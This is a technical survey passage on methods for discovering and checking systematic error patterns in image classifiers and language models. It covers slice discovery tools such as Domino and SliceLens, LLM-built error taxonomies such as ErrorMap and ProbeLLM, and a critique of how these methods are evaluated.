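Some drop is inevitable when all 16 answers must be right. A model with an independent 97% chance of being right on each answer would get all 16 right only about 61% of the time. The actual average is much higher because the errors are concentrated on a few prompts. GPT-6.2 Astra was right 97.8% of the time on a single try and 97.5% of the time on four tries in a row, so it mostly failed the same prompts every time. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a much weaker model, fell from 68.7% to 52.6% on the same comparison. Across all 18 models, about half of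 the shortfall on the strict score came from prompts that a model failed on all six recorded attempts, and half from prompts it sometimes got right.

Consistent failure on one prompt was only a weak sign of failure on its variants. Gemini 4 Carbon got a prompt right four times in a row 93.8% of the time. If its failures on the four variants in a family were unrelated, it would pass all four in 77.4% of families, and it did so in 80.5%. For each of the 12 best models, 61% to 85% of the families with any failure had failures on just one prompt.

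However, different models often failed on the same prompt. In one family of spatial reasoning prompts, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, with 78 wrong answers in 108 attempts. The other three variants together produced only 11 wrong answers, so the models can do this kind of spatial reasoning. Something about the variant they failed is repeatedly hard for models from several companies, even though Kelly and colleagues had checked that its wording and official answer were sound.

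To be included, each prompt also had to cause at least one error in a panel of earlier models, so the scores don't estimate reliability on everyday questions, where the link between variants could be stronger or weaker. Individual human testers also made mistakes, getting 90.8% of the original prompts right, and nobody measured how consistent they were across repeats and variants.

All 18 models completed a larger share of the families about mathematics and following procedures than of those about vision. For Gemini 4 Carbon, the figures were 97.5% and 69.9%. An error on one picture was a poor guide to the next version of that picture, but the errors taken together showed that the models were less reliable on vision tasks.

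## Groups of misclassified photographs and the people who interpret them

Wu and colleagues could check the distractor hypothesis against every BiDAF answer because software can recognise names and dates in text. Photographs rarely come with that kind of information, so someone who suspects that a model misses vintage cars can't look up its accuracy on them unless somebody has labelled them. *Slice discovery* algorithms instead search a collection for groups of similar images on which a model often fails. A person, or another model, then describes what the images in a group have in common.

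Describing the group turns it into a slice, meaning all photographs that fit the description. The algorithm may return only 20 photographs, but "photos of vintage cars" also includes those the model classifies correctly. The claim that the model does poorly on photos of vintage cars can therefore be false even if the description fits all 20.

### How Domino groups photographs

Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, in *An Introduction to Slice Discovery with Domino*, used ResNet-18, a small image classifier, to separate cars from everything else in 50,000 photographs. It made 155 errors. Looking through them by hand was slow and revealed few trends, and several of the supposed errors seemed to be cars with wrong labels. Their algorithm, Domino, works in three steps:

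1. It converts each photograph into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its content. Domino uses CLIP, a model that places pictures and text in the same space, so a photograph of a dashboard lies near the words "inside of a car".
2. It clusters the photographs by embedding, correct label and model prediction together.
3. It compares each cluster with the embeddings of many candidate phrases and returns the closest phrases as a description.

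The clustering step uses a *mixture model*, which treats the photographs as coming from a fixed number of overlapping clusters. For a photograph with embedding *z*, correct label *y* and prediction *ŷ*, the probability of belonging to cluster *j* is proportional to

πⱼ × N(*z*; μⱼ, Σⱼ) × Pⱼ(*y*)ᵞ × Pⱼ(*ŷ*)ᵞ.

Here πⱼ is the cluster's share of all photographs. N is a bell-shaped density with centre μⱼ and spread Σⱼ, which is high when the photograph resembles others in the cluster. Pⱼ(*y*) is the share of the cluster's photographs with label *y*, and Pⱼ(*ŷ*) is the share with prediction *ŷ*. The exponent γ sets the weight of labels and predictions relative to appearance, and its default is 10. Once the clusters stop changing, Domino returns the ones where labels and predictions differ most.

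Suppose two clusters of car photographs are equally large, and the model misses 10% of the cars in cluster A and 60% of those in cluster B. A new photograph's embedding is a million times more likely under A. (Small differences can produce a ratio this large, since about 11% in each of 128 dimensions multiplies up to a million.) If the model missed the car in this photograph, that error is six times as common in B as in A. With γ = 1, the photograph still goes to A. With γ = 10, the factor of six becomes 6¹⁰, or about 60 million, and the photograph goes to B. A second photograph with the same embedding, in which the model found the car, would go to A. Two photographs that look the same can therefore go to different clusters because the model got one right and the other wrong.

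Domino found a group of 15 car photographs, and the phrases it returned for them suggested that the model misses cars photographed from the inside. Other groups seemed to show racing cars, police vehicles and vintage trucks. The images in one group had nothing obvious in common.

### Tests with planted weaknesses

Nobody has a complete list of a real model's weaknesses, so Eyuboglu and colleagues created some on purpose. In one case, they trained a model on celebrity photographs to detect neckties, choosing the photographs so that ties and glasses usually appeared together. The model was right about 99.1% of people without a tie, but only 51.9% of people with glasses and no tie. Domino then found a group whose ten most typical images all showed someone with glasses and no tie.

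This gives Domino a perfect score on *precision at 10*, the share of a group's ten most typical images that belong to the planted slice. But Eyuboglu and colleagues report that Domino missed more than 60% of the slices across thousands of models with planted weaknesses, although it was the best method they tried.

Some planted weaknesses are also easier to find than others. *Domino* (2022) found that a simple table comparing labels with predictions sometimes worked better than the mixture model when the weakness came from a strong correlation, like the one between ties and glasses. *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (2022) warns that tests with a single planted weakness are easier than realistic ones, where a model has several.

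That paper also introduced PlaneSpot, an alternative to Domino. PlaneSpot takes embeddings from the last hidden layer of the model being tested instead of from CLIP. It reduces them to two dimensions, adds the model's confidence to each, and clusters the results. It then ranks the clusters by their error rate multiplied by their number of errors, which favours large groups.

High precision at 10 shows that an algorithm can find images from a slice already known to be weak, but not that a person looking at a group from an ordinary model will describe a real weakness.

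### Sixty groups and 180 descriptions

Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested this with a ResNet-18 they had trained further on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. They planted no weaknesses in the model. They ran the algorithms separately on the photographs containing each of five kinds of object (aeroplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli), so every error was a failure to detect an object that was there.

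For each object, the researchers took the top four groups from Domino and the top four from PlaneSpot. They also made four groups by drawing misclassified photographs at random, to imitate someone who just looks through errors. This gave 60 groups.

The 15 participants were computer science students who had taken a graduate course in machine learning or computer vision, or had worked in the field. Each looked at 12 groups without knowing which algorithm had produced them, and three participants saw each group. For each group, a participant saw up to 20 photographs, with the errors outlined in red, and could compare them with a random sample of photographs of the same object. The participant then described one kind of photograph on which the model does badly, marked the photographs that fitted the description, and rated how hard the description was to write.

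Johnson and colleagues then checked the descriptions. They used CLIP to rank photographs by similarity to each description, looked through the closest ones, and kept up to 40 that matched it. They found at least 15 matching photographs for 136 of the 180 descriptions and dropped the other 44 descriptions. They counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy on these photographs was at least 20 percentage points lower than on a comparison sample of photographs of the same object.

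By this standard, 70 of the 136 descriptions (51%) were correct. The table shows the results for each source of groups, along with two other ways of checking the descriptions.

| | Random errors | PlaneSpot | Domino |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs that fitted the description, out of 20 | 8.8 | 12.8 | 12.9 |
| Correct descriptions, main method | 35% | 49% | 73% |
| Correct, compared with all photographs of the object | 20% | 41% | 53% |
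| Correct, with a different search for matching photographs | 48% | 67% | 89% |

Domino clearly helped. Its lead over random errors is too large to be plausibly due to chance, and it stayed statistically significant when the researchers required a gap of 10 or 40 points instead of 20. PlaneSpot's lead was not significant under the main method. Even with Domino, about one in four testable descriptions was wrong.

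### Why a fitting description can be false

Most earlier evaluations judged groups by their *coherence*, or how well a single description fits the images. If people could easily say what a group had in common, researchers took this as a sign that the algorithm had found a real weakness.

Johnson and colleagues found no connection, among the Domino and PlaneSpot groups, between the number of photographs that fitted a description and how far the model's accuracy fell on matching photographs. The rank correlation was 0.08, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the two orderings are the same. Descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 photographs were correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all descriptions of these groups.

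The likely explanation is that the algorithms select errors from within a slice. Suppose 300 of the photographs show giraffes with zebras, and the model finds the giraffe in 270 of them. The 30 failures look alike and share a wrong prediction, so an algorithm like Domino tends to group them together and leave most of the 270 successes elsewhere. A participant might then see 20 photographs, 16 of them with red borders, that all fit the description "giraffes with zebras". But the model's accuracy on all 300 photographs is 90%, compared with 83% on all giraffe photographs in the study, so in this example the model is more likely to succeed when zebras are present.

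This resembles the mistake of reading only a model's errors, but it is harder to notice because the group usually includes some photographs the model classified correctly. The 80% error rate on screen describes a sample that the algorithm chose partly because the model had failed on it, so it doesn't measure the error rate for the whole slice.

Johnson and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis and did not test it separately. With about 85 descriptions, the data rule out a strong relationship between fit and truth but are compatible with a weak one, up to a correlation of about 0.3. Even if there is a weak relationship, a user should test the description on other photographs that match it, however well it fits the group. Johnson and colleagues suggest that tools should look for counterexamples, since existing tools often retrieve more images like those that inspired the description.

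### Three viewers, different descriptions

People often made different claims after viewing the same 20 photographs. All three viewers gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the Domino and PlaneSpot groups, and three different descriptions for 30%. For one group where they agreed, all three wrote that the model does badly on broccoli on pizza.

If anything, the 25% is too high, because Johnson and colleagues counted two descriptions as equivalent if either of two annotators thought they meant the same thing. The annotators disagreed about 22 of the 48 pairs counted as equivalent.

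Different descriptions of a group can all be true, since a model may have trouble with both distant giraffes and giraffes behind trees, so the group alone doesn't determine which general claim to make. In a pilot, participants who could write whatever they wanted often combined two descriptions, such as silhouetted giraffes or giraffes with a striped animal. For the main study, the researchers asked for a single concept that matched as many of the photographs as possible. This made the descriptions easier to check, but it also encouraged participants to look for whatever fit the most photographs.

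### How far the study reaches

The order of the three methods is better established than the percentages. Domino came first and random errors last in all three versions of the test, and the correlation between fit and correctness stayed between 0.06 and 0.08. But the share of testable descriptions that were correct ranged from 37% to 68%, depending on how Johnson and colleagues searched for matching photographs and what they compared them with. CLIP tends to retrieve photographs in which the object is easy to see. The model being tested found broccoli in 88% of the photographs closest to "a photo of broccoli", but in only 58% of all photographs with broccoli.

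Dropping 44 descriptions adds more uncertainty. The share of all 180 that are true could be anywhere from 39%, if none of the 44 are true, to 63%, if all of them are. Some descriptions marked false may also be partly right, because a real drop of 15 points counts as false under the main threshold.

Two features of the test may have helped Domino. Domino uses CLIP to form its groups, and the researchers also used CLIP to find photographs for checking the descriptions. They searched the same test photographs that the algorithms had already examined, so the check did not use a fully separate holdout set. Any overlap with the 20 photographs on screen would make the descriptions look more accurate than they are.

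The study also covers 15 students, one small model and five familiar objects. A radiologist looking at X-rays might recognise patterns that students would miss, or might have firm expectations that lead to different mistakes. Participants could not test a description and revise it, although several said they wanted to see more photographs. The results therefore show how well people do when they look at a group once, and they could do better with a tool that let them test their ideas.

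### More coherent groups

Later methods try to find better groups, but most of their evaluations don't repeat the check that Johnson and colleagues made.

Yu, Zou and colleagues, in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, propose a measure of coherence that needs no labelled slices. They link every image to its nearest neighbours in an embedding space. The coherence of a group is the number of links between its members divided by its size, so a group of 20 images with 100 internal links scores 5. Their algorithm chooses a group by maximising

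Σᵢ *wᵢlᵢ* + λ Σᵢ Σⱼ *wᵢwⱼqᵢⱼ*,

where *wᵢ* is close to 1 if image *i* is in the group, *lᵢ* is the model's loss on it (a measure of how wrong the model is), and *qᵢⱼ* is 1 if *j* is one of *i*'s nearest neighbours. A limit on the sum of the weights keeps the group small, and λ sets the importance of coherence.

This method had higher precision at 10 than Domino on 886 models with planted weaknesses, for all three kinds of weakness. For example, when the weakness came from rare training examples, it scored 61.1% and Domino scored 52.5%. Yu and colleagues say they emphasize coherence more than how badly the model does on the group.

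In one of their case studies, a classifier recognised 61.2% of toxic comments overall, but only 25.2% of those in the group their algorithm found. They asked ChatGPT how ten comments from the group differed from ten other toxic comments, and it answered, in part, that those from the group defended marginalised people. They confirmed that most comments in the group were positive about minorities, and suggested that the classifier tends to treat excessively positive comments of this kind as harmless, even when they are toxic. But they had only confirmed that the description fits the group. To test the claim about the classifier, they would need to measure its accuracy on all toxic comments that fit the description, including those it catches. Their evaluation tests coherence and whether the algorithm recovers planted slices, but not whether new descriptions are true.

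### Errors with a shared cause

Instead of asking whether images look alike, Wang, Adebayo and colleagues (2023), in *Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings*, require the errors in a group to have the same cause in the training data. Their method estimates how much the loss on a test image would change if developers retrained the model without a particular training image. The estimate for training image *z′* and test image *z* is

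I(*z′*, *z*) = ∇L(*z′*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(*z*),

where ∇L describes how the loss changes with the model's weights and H describes how the training loss curves around them. The method compresses these estimates into a short list of numbers for each test image, an *influence embedding*, and clusters the lists.

This can reveal groups that a person looking only for a shared subject would probably dismiss as incoherent. In one group of ImageNet photographs, a ResNet-18 often misclassified both vine snakes and analogue clocks. The four training images that most worsened the model's answers on this group all contained a clock hand, which the model apparently confuses with a thin snake.

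The method beat Domino in eight of nine comparisons on planted weaknesses. In a separate experiment, Wang and colleagues added a tag, stripe or blur to all training X-rays of one age group and left the test X-rays unchanged. The method found the resulting errors, and about 80% of the most harmful training images had the added mark. This is decent evidence that the method can trace errors to a known cause.

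The descriptions remain untested for ordinary models. In a set of news articles, the method found 45 business stories that a classifier had labelled as world news. Wang and colleagues suggested that the classifier may label any text that names a country as world news, but they didn't report how often it correctly labels business stories that name countries.

The clustering also separates errors from successes, much as Domino's does. If only the model's last layer counts, the similarity between two examples is

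(*y* − *p*)ᵀ(*y′* − *p′*) × *x*ᵀ*x′*,

where *y* is the correct answer, *p* contains the model's predicted probabilities and *x* is the example's representation in the last layer. When the model is confidently right, *y* − *p* is close to zero. A business story that names a country and gets the right label is therefore unlikely to join the 45 that got the wrong one. The 0% accuracy in the group says little about all such stories, even if the errors do share a cause.

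### Explanations from a model's own concepts

A *concept bottleneck model* first predicts concepts that people can understand, such as a bird's size, and then uses only those predictions to produce its final answer. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) uses this design to explain groups of errors through the concepts the model used, instead of using a separate language model to describe each group.

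CB-SLICE, published in May 2026, finds the concepts that most affect the model's answers on misclassified images and clusters those images by their predicted concepts. It then changes one predicted concept at a time and checks whether an image would still belong to its group. It explains each group by the concepts whose changes most affect membership.

Earlier work on a set of bird photographs had treated land birds against a water background as a known weakness. Konforti and colleagues found a group of land birds that the model had misclassified as water birds after wrongly predicting that they were medium-sized. The size error plausibly explains the misclassification, because about 94% of the medium-sized birds in the data are water birds. Konforti and colleagues also note that the model correctly classified about 80% of land birds on water, so the background alone can't explain the failures.

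However, CB-SLICE clusters only errors, so its groups contain no correct predictions from which to calculate an error rate. Konforti and colleagues measured how well the groups matched known slices and used examples to compare the explanations with those of other methods. They did not test whether newly described slices have unusually high error rates. The design would also allow a direct counterfactual test, in which researchers correct the predicted size of each bird and count how many final answers become right. CB-SLICE's scores instead measure changes in the model's probabilities and in group membership.

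### Starting with the description

*SliceLens* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, December 2025) comes closest to checking whether a description is true. Before any clustering, a language model proposes descriptions of likely failures, such as "bicycle at night". Another model then scores how well each object in the photographs fits the description, from 0 to 1. If the description identifies a real weakness, errors should become more common as the score rises. Errors on bicycles became less common as the score for "bicycle at night" rose, so SliceLens rejected that description.

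The revised version, *GH-ESD* (2025), uses both correctly and incorrectly detected objects, which addresses the main problem in the Johnson study. Its test is still fairly lenient, because it keeps a description if the steepest slope in any of many overlapping score ranges exceeds 0.2. An error rate that rises from 0% to just over 10% as the score goes from 0.5 to 1 would pass, even if the model did worse on other objects. A stricter version based on rank correlation, with a correction for testing many descriptions, performed about equally well.

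The main evaluation of SliceLens tests whether it finds the right images, but not whether it describes them correctly. Three computer vision researchers defined groups of real errors made by object detectors, and annotators spent 1,500 hours matching images to them. SliceLens scored 0.73 on precision at 10, compared with 0.31 for the best competitor in the original paper and 0.63 for a stronger competitor in the revised one. For the group the researchers called "Person in the car missed", the best match from SliceLens was "out of focus person", which scored 0.9 because nine of its ten images belonged to the group. A developer who acted on that description would collect blurry photographs instead of photographs of people in cars.

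A separate comparison in GH-ESD does use the wording. A language model judged that 74% of the 102 descriptions matched one of the researchers' groups in meaning, and that the descriptions covered 90% of those groups. This is better evidence, but it measures agreement with a list of known weaknesses. To build the benchmark, Zhang and colleagues had also replaced the detectors' predictions outside the listed groups with correct answers, so a true description of a weakness missing from the list would look false.

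*SliceLens* also used one description to repair a detector. Further training that gave extra weight to images with bicycles partly hidden by people raised average precision on bicycles from 27.2 to 33.6, while ordinary further training raised it to only 28.6. This suggests that the description is useful, but the weighted training also used a learning rate five times as high. Without a run that uses the same learning rate and gives extra weight to randomly chosen bicycle images, it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the description.

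## Failure categories written by language models

SliceLens uses a language model to suggest what some misclassified images have in common. When the errors are in text, a language model can do the whole job of a human error analyst, which is to read each wrong answer, explain it and sort the explanations into categories. It can do this for thousands of answers, whereas Seo and colleagues read 50. But the explanations may still be wrong, and the categories may not apply to new inputs.

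### How ErrorMap builds its categories

Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas*, describe a method of this kind, ErrorMap, and a general list of failure categories, ErrorAtlas, that they built with it. ErrorAtlas covers 83 language models and 35 datasets, including mathematics, medicine, tables and code. ErrorMap works as follows:

1. An analyst model receives a question, a model's wrong answer, the official answer if there is one, and up to three correct answers from other models. For ErrorAtlas, the analyst was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI.
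2. The analyst lists what a correct answer needs and checks the wrong answer against each item, quoting the relevant passages.
3. It picks out the first major error, summarises it and gives it a short label in its own words.
4. A language model reads the labels in batches of up to 500 and writes a list of categories, which it revises after each batch.
5. It assigns each label to one category. Repeating steps 4 and 5 inside a category produces subcategories, up to three levels deep.

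To limit the cost, Ashury-Tahan and colleagues sampled about 10% of each model's failures on each dataset, which gave them 7,049 wrong answers. ErrorMap sorted these into 17 categories. The largest is "missing required element", with 15.6% of the errors, followed by misinterpreting the task (11.5%), logical reasoning errors (9.1%), incorrect identification (9.0%), computation errors (8.5%) and formatting errors (7.7%). Factual errors account for 5.7%, and unjustified refusals for 1.4%.

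Ashury-Tahan and colleagues consider missing elements an overlooked problem, since researchers write far more about faulty reasoning and invented facts. In one of their examples, a model had to solve *a*³ + *b*³ + *c*³ = 2001 in positive integers. It found the numbers 10, 10 and 1, but its final answer gave only one of the three possible orders. In another, someone asked what the drug Tasmar contains. GPT-4o named the active ingredient and described what the drug does, but left out the 13 inactive ingredients in the official answer, such as talc and titanium dioxide.

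### What a category predicts

Both answers are incomplete, but they seem to have little else in common. Knowing that a model left out two orderings of a solution gives little reason to expect it to leave out the talc in a pill.

"Missing required element" describes answers rather than inputs, so it isn't a slice. Nobody can tell whether a new question belongs to the category until the model has answered it. The category also has no error rate of its own, because every answer in it is wrong by definition, and ErrorMap analyses only wrong answers, so there are no successes to compare them with. The 15.6% is close to what earlier sections called coverage, except that coverage is measured for a slice of inputs, which this category doesn't define.

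Some of the subcategories come closer to a slice. One is called "missing prompt repetition", which suggests prompts that tell the model to repeat the request before answering. A tester could collect such prompts and count how often a model complies. "Questions that ask for a complete list" would be another candidate, and it might explain both the equation and the drug failures. ErrorMap can help someone think of such hypotheses, but testing them requires new data.

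The categories are more useful for comparing models that answered the same questions. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues compared two versions of Google's Gemini 1.5 on one set of benchmarks, and the larger version, Pro, made noticeably fewer computation errors than Flash. Because both answered the same questions, Pro also made these errors at a lower rate, and it should do so on similar questions if the labels are right.

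Comparing shares of errors is riskier. Suppose one model makes 100 errors, 30 of them in computation, and another makes 50, 20 of them in computation. Computation errors are a larger share of the second model's errors (40% against 30%), even though the second model is better at computation. *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* makes some comparisons of this kind. For example, it finds that reasoning errors are a larger share of GPT-4o's errors than of Gemini 1.5 Pro's on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning.

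The boundaries between categories also affect the conclusions. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues report that about 44% of errors on three demanding benchmarks have little to do with reasoning, and they infer that benchmarks often don't measure what they are meant to. But computation errors alone account for 22% of the errors, and one of the benchmarks consists of olympiad mathematics, where getting the algebra right is arguably part of the skill.

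### Checking the analyst

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues had another language model, Qwen2.5-72B, check the case explanations, and it accepted 91.1% on average. They also gave it errors with both the assigned category and a random alternative, and it chose the assigned one 92% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, but the choice is often easy, for example when the error is an arithmetic slip and the alternative is "inappropriate refusal".

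A different check was less favourable. The analyst labelled the same wrong answers again under reworded instructions, and in 25 of 100 pairs of labels compared by hand, the two labels named different errors. The analyst is supposed to find the first major error, so at least one label in each of these 25 pairs should be wrong. That would make at least 12.5% of the 200 labels wrong, compared with the 8.9% of explanations that Qwen rejected.

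The real figure could be lower, because one mistake can have two fair descriptions. If a model writes that mRNA carries amino acids to the ribosome, it may have a fact wrong or may have confused the roles of two molecules. The figure could also be higher, because an analyst can give the same wrong explanation twice. This is more likely because the analyst is instructed to avoid labels like "wrong multiple choice selection" and to name an underlying reasoning error instead. These instructions encourage it to supply a cause even when the answer shows only that the model chose the wrong option.

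The categories at the top of the list are stable, but some of the others are not. With reworded instructions and a 15% sample, a second list matched the original with 88% precision and 88% recall. With a smaller analyst model and a 5% sample, every category in the new list had a counterpart in the original, but the new list recovered only 52% of the original categories and had no category corresponding to factual errors.

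Ashury-Tahan and colleagues also report that ErrorMap's breakdown of GPT-4o's errors on MMLU-Pro resembles one that people had made by hand. This gives some support to the totals in each category, but two analysts can agree on totals and still disagree about individual answers. People also label errors unreliably, which limits how much a match with their breakdown can show.

### Failures next to successes

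Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *PROBELLM*, do use successes. Their system, ProbeLLM, also writes its own questions. It starts from benchmark questions and grows a tree of new ones, either by moving to a topic it hasn't tried or by varying a question it already has. A language model with web search and a Python interpreter writes each question and works out the correct answer. To decide where to go next, ProbeLLM follows the branch *v* below question *u* with the highest value of

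*p*(*v*) + β √(ln *N*(*u*) / *N*(*v*)).

Here *p*(*v*) is the share of questions generated from *v* that the tested model got wrong, and *N* is the number of times the search has passed through a question. The left term favours branches that have produced many failures, the right term favours branches with few attempts, and β sets the balance between them.

ProbeLLM then groups the failures by both topic and how the tested model failed. A language model describes the mismatch between each wrong answer and the correct one. ProbeLLM embeds each question together with this description, and a clustering algorithm finds dense regions among the embeddings. For each cluster, ProbeLLM gives a language model a few typical failures and a few at the cluster's edge, each paired with the most similar question that the tested model got right. The language model uses these to describe the failure and its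 boundary.

One cluster concerns database design. The tested model set up a separate table for authors, as good practice requires, but also kept an author column in the table of books, so changing an author's name would mean editing both tables. According to the cluster's description, the model copied common templates without checking the rules. This description is much more specific than "logical reasoning error", and someone could use it to choose inputs for testing the explanation.

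Huang and colleagues didn't report such a test. Five annotators rated the descriptions 4.3 out of 5 for faithfulness to the failures in the cluster, and identified a failure inserted from another cluster 93% of the time. These results show that the clusters are coherent, but coherence was a poor indicator of truth in Johnson and colleagues' study of photographs. A few nearby successes may well help a language model avoid describing a failure too broadly, but they can't show how often the tested model succeeds across all the inputs that fit the description.

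The error rates from the search cannot fill this gap either, because ProbeLLM steered towards questions that the model was likely to fail. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, gave wrong answers to 68% of the questions that ProbeLLM generated from one general knowledge benchmark.

The mathematical argument for ProbeLLM also assumes part of what needs to be shown. It treats failures as the result of systematic gaps in knowledge, so that the model has at least some minimum probability of failing on prompts close to any failure. Testing enough variants will then almost certainly produce another failure. But this is true however small the probability is, just as it is when a single prompt is repeated, so it also holds for questions the model usually handles well. A second failure therefore isn't enough to confirm a pattern. Kelly and colleagues also found that recent models that failed one prompt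 usually passed its close variants.

### More kinds of failure or more failures

Across 12 models, the number of failure clusters rose with the average error rate (correlation 0.864). Huang and colleagues conclude that models with higher error rates tend to fail in more diverse ways. However, every model was tested on 500 questions, so a higher error rate also means more failures to cluster. They report cluster sizes for four of the models, and the number of failures can be calculated from those models' error rates.

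| Model | Failures in 500 questions | Clusters | Average failures per cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 209 | 10 | 10.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 293 | 11 | 13.6 |
| Ministral 14B | 325 | 18 | 10.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 400 | 19 | 12.6 |

Llama 3.1 8B has nearly twice as many failures as DeepSeek-V3.2 and nearly twice as many clusters, of about the same size. If both models failed in the same ways, we might expect Llama to have larger clusters rather than more of them, unless the algorithm splits one kind of failure into several clusters once it has enough examples. The embeddings also include the question, so the same mistake on two topics can end up in two clusters. A weak model that makes the same mistake on many topics could therefore appear to have many kinds of failure.

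The number of failures doesn't fully explain the number of clusters either. On questions written by Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash had a 31% error rate and 6 clusters, while GPT-5.2 had a 32% error rate and 10 clusters. Among Mistral's models, the error rate fell from 81% for the oldest to 57% for the newest, but both had 16 clusters. The cluster count evidently carries some information beyond the number of failures, but it's unclear whether that information is about kinds of failure.

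A fairer comparison would draw the same number of failures from each model, say 200, and cluster those. If Llama still had more clusters than DeepSeek, the difference couldn't be due to Llama having more failures. Without this comparison, the 0.864 doesn't show that weaker models fail in more ways.

### Patterns known in advance

The results of the methods so far can't be checked against a known answer, because nobody knows what a model's real failure patterns are. Stringham and colleagues partly solved this by using datasets where every question already has a label. MathCAMPS, for example, has 4,900 school mathematics problems, each labelled with one of 49 skills from a curriculum. If a model does badly on one of these skills, an automated analyst given the errors without the labels should find that weakness.

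To decide which skills count, they define the *error ratio* as the number of wrong answers in a group divided by the number of right ones. They set the threshold at 0.5, or one wrong answer for every two right ones, which is an error rate of one in three. An error ratio of *r* corresponds to an error rate of *r*/(1 + *r*).

By this standard, GPT-4o had one failure pattern on MathCAMPS, the one mentioned earlier, which covered 11.2% of its errors. The older GPT-3.5-turbo had five, which together covered 37.6% of its errors. So most of both models' errors fell outside the patterns.

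The error ratio has two weaknesses as a definition. First, it doesn't account for how the model does elsewhere. On the mathematics questions of MMLU, an older and broader benchmark, every subject passed the threshold for GPT-3.5-turbo, and the "patterns" covered 100% of its errors. A user would learn just as much from hearing that the model is bad at mathematics. Second, the ratio has no finite value when a model gets everything wrong. Stringham and colleagues left out a skill with 0% accuracy so that it wouldn't skew the analysis, although that is the kind of pattern people would most want to know about.

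They then tested four automated methods:

- *Direct* gives GPT-4o all the wrongly answered questions and asks what they have in common.
- *D5* asks how the wrongly answered questions differ from the correctly answered ones.
- *IntegrAI* clusters embeddings of the questions, describes each cluster, and refines the description with similar questions from outside the cluster.
- *Mapper Graphs* links overlapping clusters and merges them where this raises the product of error ratio and coverage.

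A language model compared each known pattern with the closest description from each method and scored the match from 1 (none) to 5 (perfect). Its scores agreed well with a person's. According to Stringham and colleagues, a description that scores 4 usually captures the pattern in enough detail, while one that scores 3 often omits something important and can mislead.

| Method | GPT-4o, MathCAMPS (1 pattern) | GPT-3.5-turbo, MathCAMPS (5) | GPT-3.5-turbo, MMLU mathematics (5) | GPT-3.5-turbo, MMLU health (2) |
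|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 3.0 | 3.7 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| D5 | 2.7 | 2.4 | 2.9 | 2.8 |
| IntegrAI | 3.0 | 3.1 | 2.4 | 2.7 |
| Mapper Graphs | not reported | 3.0 | 4.5 | 1.7 |

Most scores were around 3, so the methods usually found something related to the true pattern but not the pattern itself. Having only one pattern to find didn't make the task easier. Including the tested model's written reasoning sometimes helped but sometimes hurt, partly because the descriptions then shifted to general features, such as the number of steps a problem needs.

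Surprisingly, Direct, which is given only errors, did better than D5, which is also given successes. This does not necessarily contradict the lesson of the BiDAF study, because the score measures only whether each true pattern appears somewhere in the output and doesn't penalize false descriptions. A method that lists every topic among the errors will include the real weak spots along with topics the model handles well. Stringham and colleagues acknowledge that they have no automatic way to judge the full set of descriptions. The result suggests that a language model can propose good candidates from errors alone, but it doesn't show how many bad ones the model also proposes.

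### Teaching the patterns to people

A correct description helps a user only if the user can recognise the inputs it covers. Mozannar and colleagues taught people descriptions of GPT-3.5-turbo's strengths and weaknesses, but this didn't improve the answers that people and the model produced together. Stringham and colleagues later suspected that the measure was the problem, since someone may know that the model will get a question wrong and still be unable to answer it. They reused the descriptions but asked 20 participants only whether they would rely on the model for each of 20 questions, before and after being taught the descriptions.

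Of the 20 participants, 18 got better at predicting where the model would fail, and the average improvement was large compared with the differences between people. Some of the improvement may have come from practice, because everyone saw the same 20 questions twice and the study had no comparison group that went without teaching.

Accuracy also fell sharply on some subjects, which the average doesn't show. It rose from 13% to 87% on questions about global facts, but fell from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios and from 50% to 8% on machine learning. Where accuracy fell, participants seem to have matched questions to descriptions that didn't clearly apply. A vague description can therefore make predictions worse, even if it is true of the cases it was based on.

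### Categories that run as code

Defining a failure pattern as a computer program leaves less room for such disagreements. *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (Kim, Berg-KirkPatrick and D'Antoni, 2026) represents each pattern as a short Python function, or *filter*, that reads a model's output as it is written and stops the output if it matches the pattern.

One method uses a checker, such as a compiler, to separate a small model's valid outputs from its invalid ones. It groups the invalid outputs by error message, and GPT-5.4-mini writes filters for each group. The method keeps a filter only if it catches invalid outputs and blocks no more than about 1% of valid ones. This compares failures with successes, which ErrorMap does not do.

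Qwen 2.5 7B's errors were highly concentrated when it wrote functions in MLIR, a language used inside compilers. Kim and colleagues learned 20 filters for this task, and the three most active caught 51.7% of the errors (95% interval: 44.4% to 59.0%). One of the three looks for a few operations, such as `torch.aten.softmax`, that don't exist in the version of MLIR they used. The width of the interval implies about 180 errors, so most must come from outputs that weren't used to write the filters, which began with a sample of 50.

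But the model's task was just to write any valid function, so the 51.7% comes from answering essentially one request many times. Repetition is less surprising there than it would be across varied requests. The model's errors on other tasks were mostly less concentrated.

| Task for Qwen 2.5 7B | Errors caught by the top three filters | Errors caught by all filters |
|---|---|---|
| MLIR functions | 51.7% | 74.2% |
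| Summaries that must not reveal private data | 48.8% | 92.7% |
| Molecules for possible drugs | 35.5% | 58.1% |
| SQL database queries | 24.3% | 27.0% |
| TypeScript programs | 16.5% | 71.3% |

In the TypeScript test, the model had to solve 50 different programming problems, and the top three filters caught only about one error in six. The share differed for other models on the same task, and was 75.2% for the smaller Qwen 2.5 1.5B.

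Many of Llama 3.1 8B's SQL errors had an obvious common form, even though the filters caught under 10% of its SQL errors. The model often wrote queries that used a column called `results.status`, which doesn't exist in the database. A filter can't block this safely, because the database does have a column called `results.statusId`, and the two names are identical until the model writes the last two letters. A low figure therefore doesn't prove that errors are scattered.

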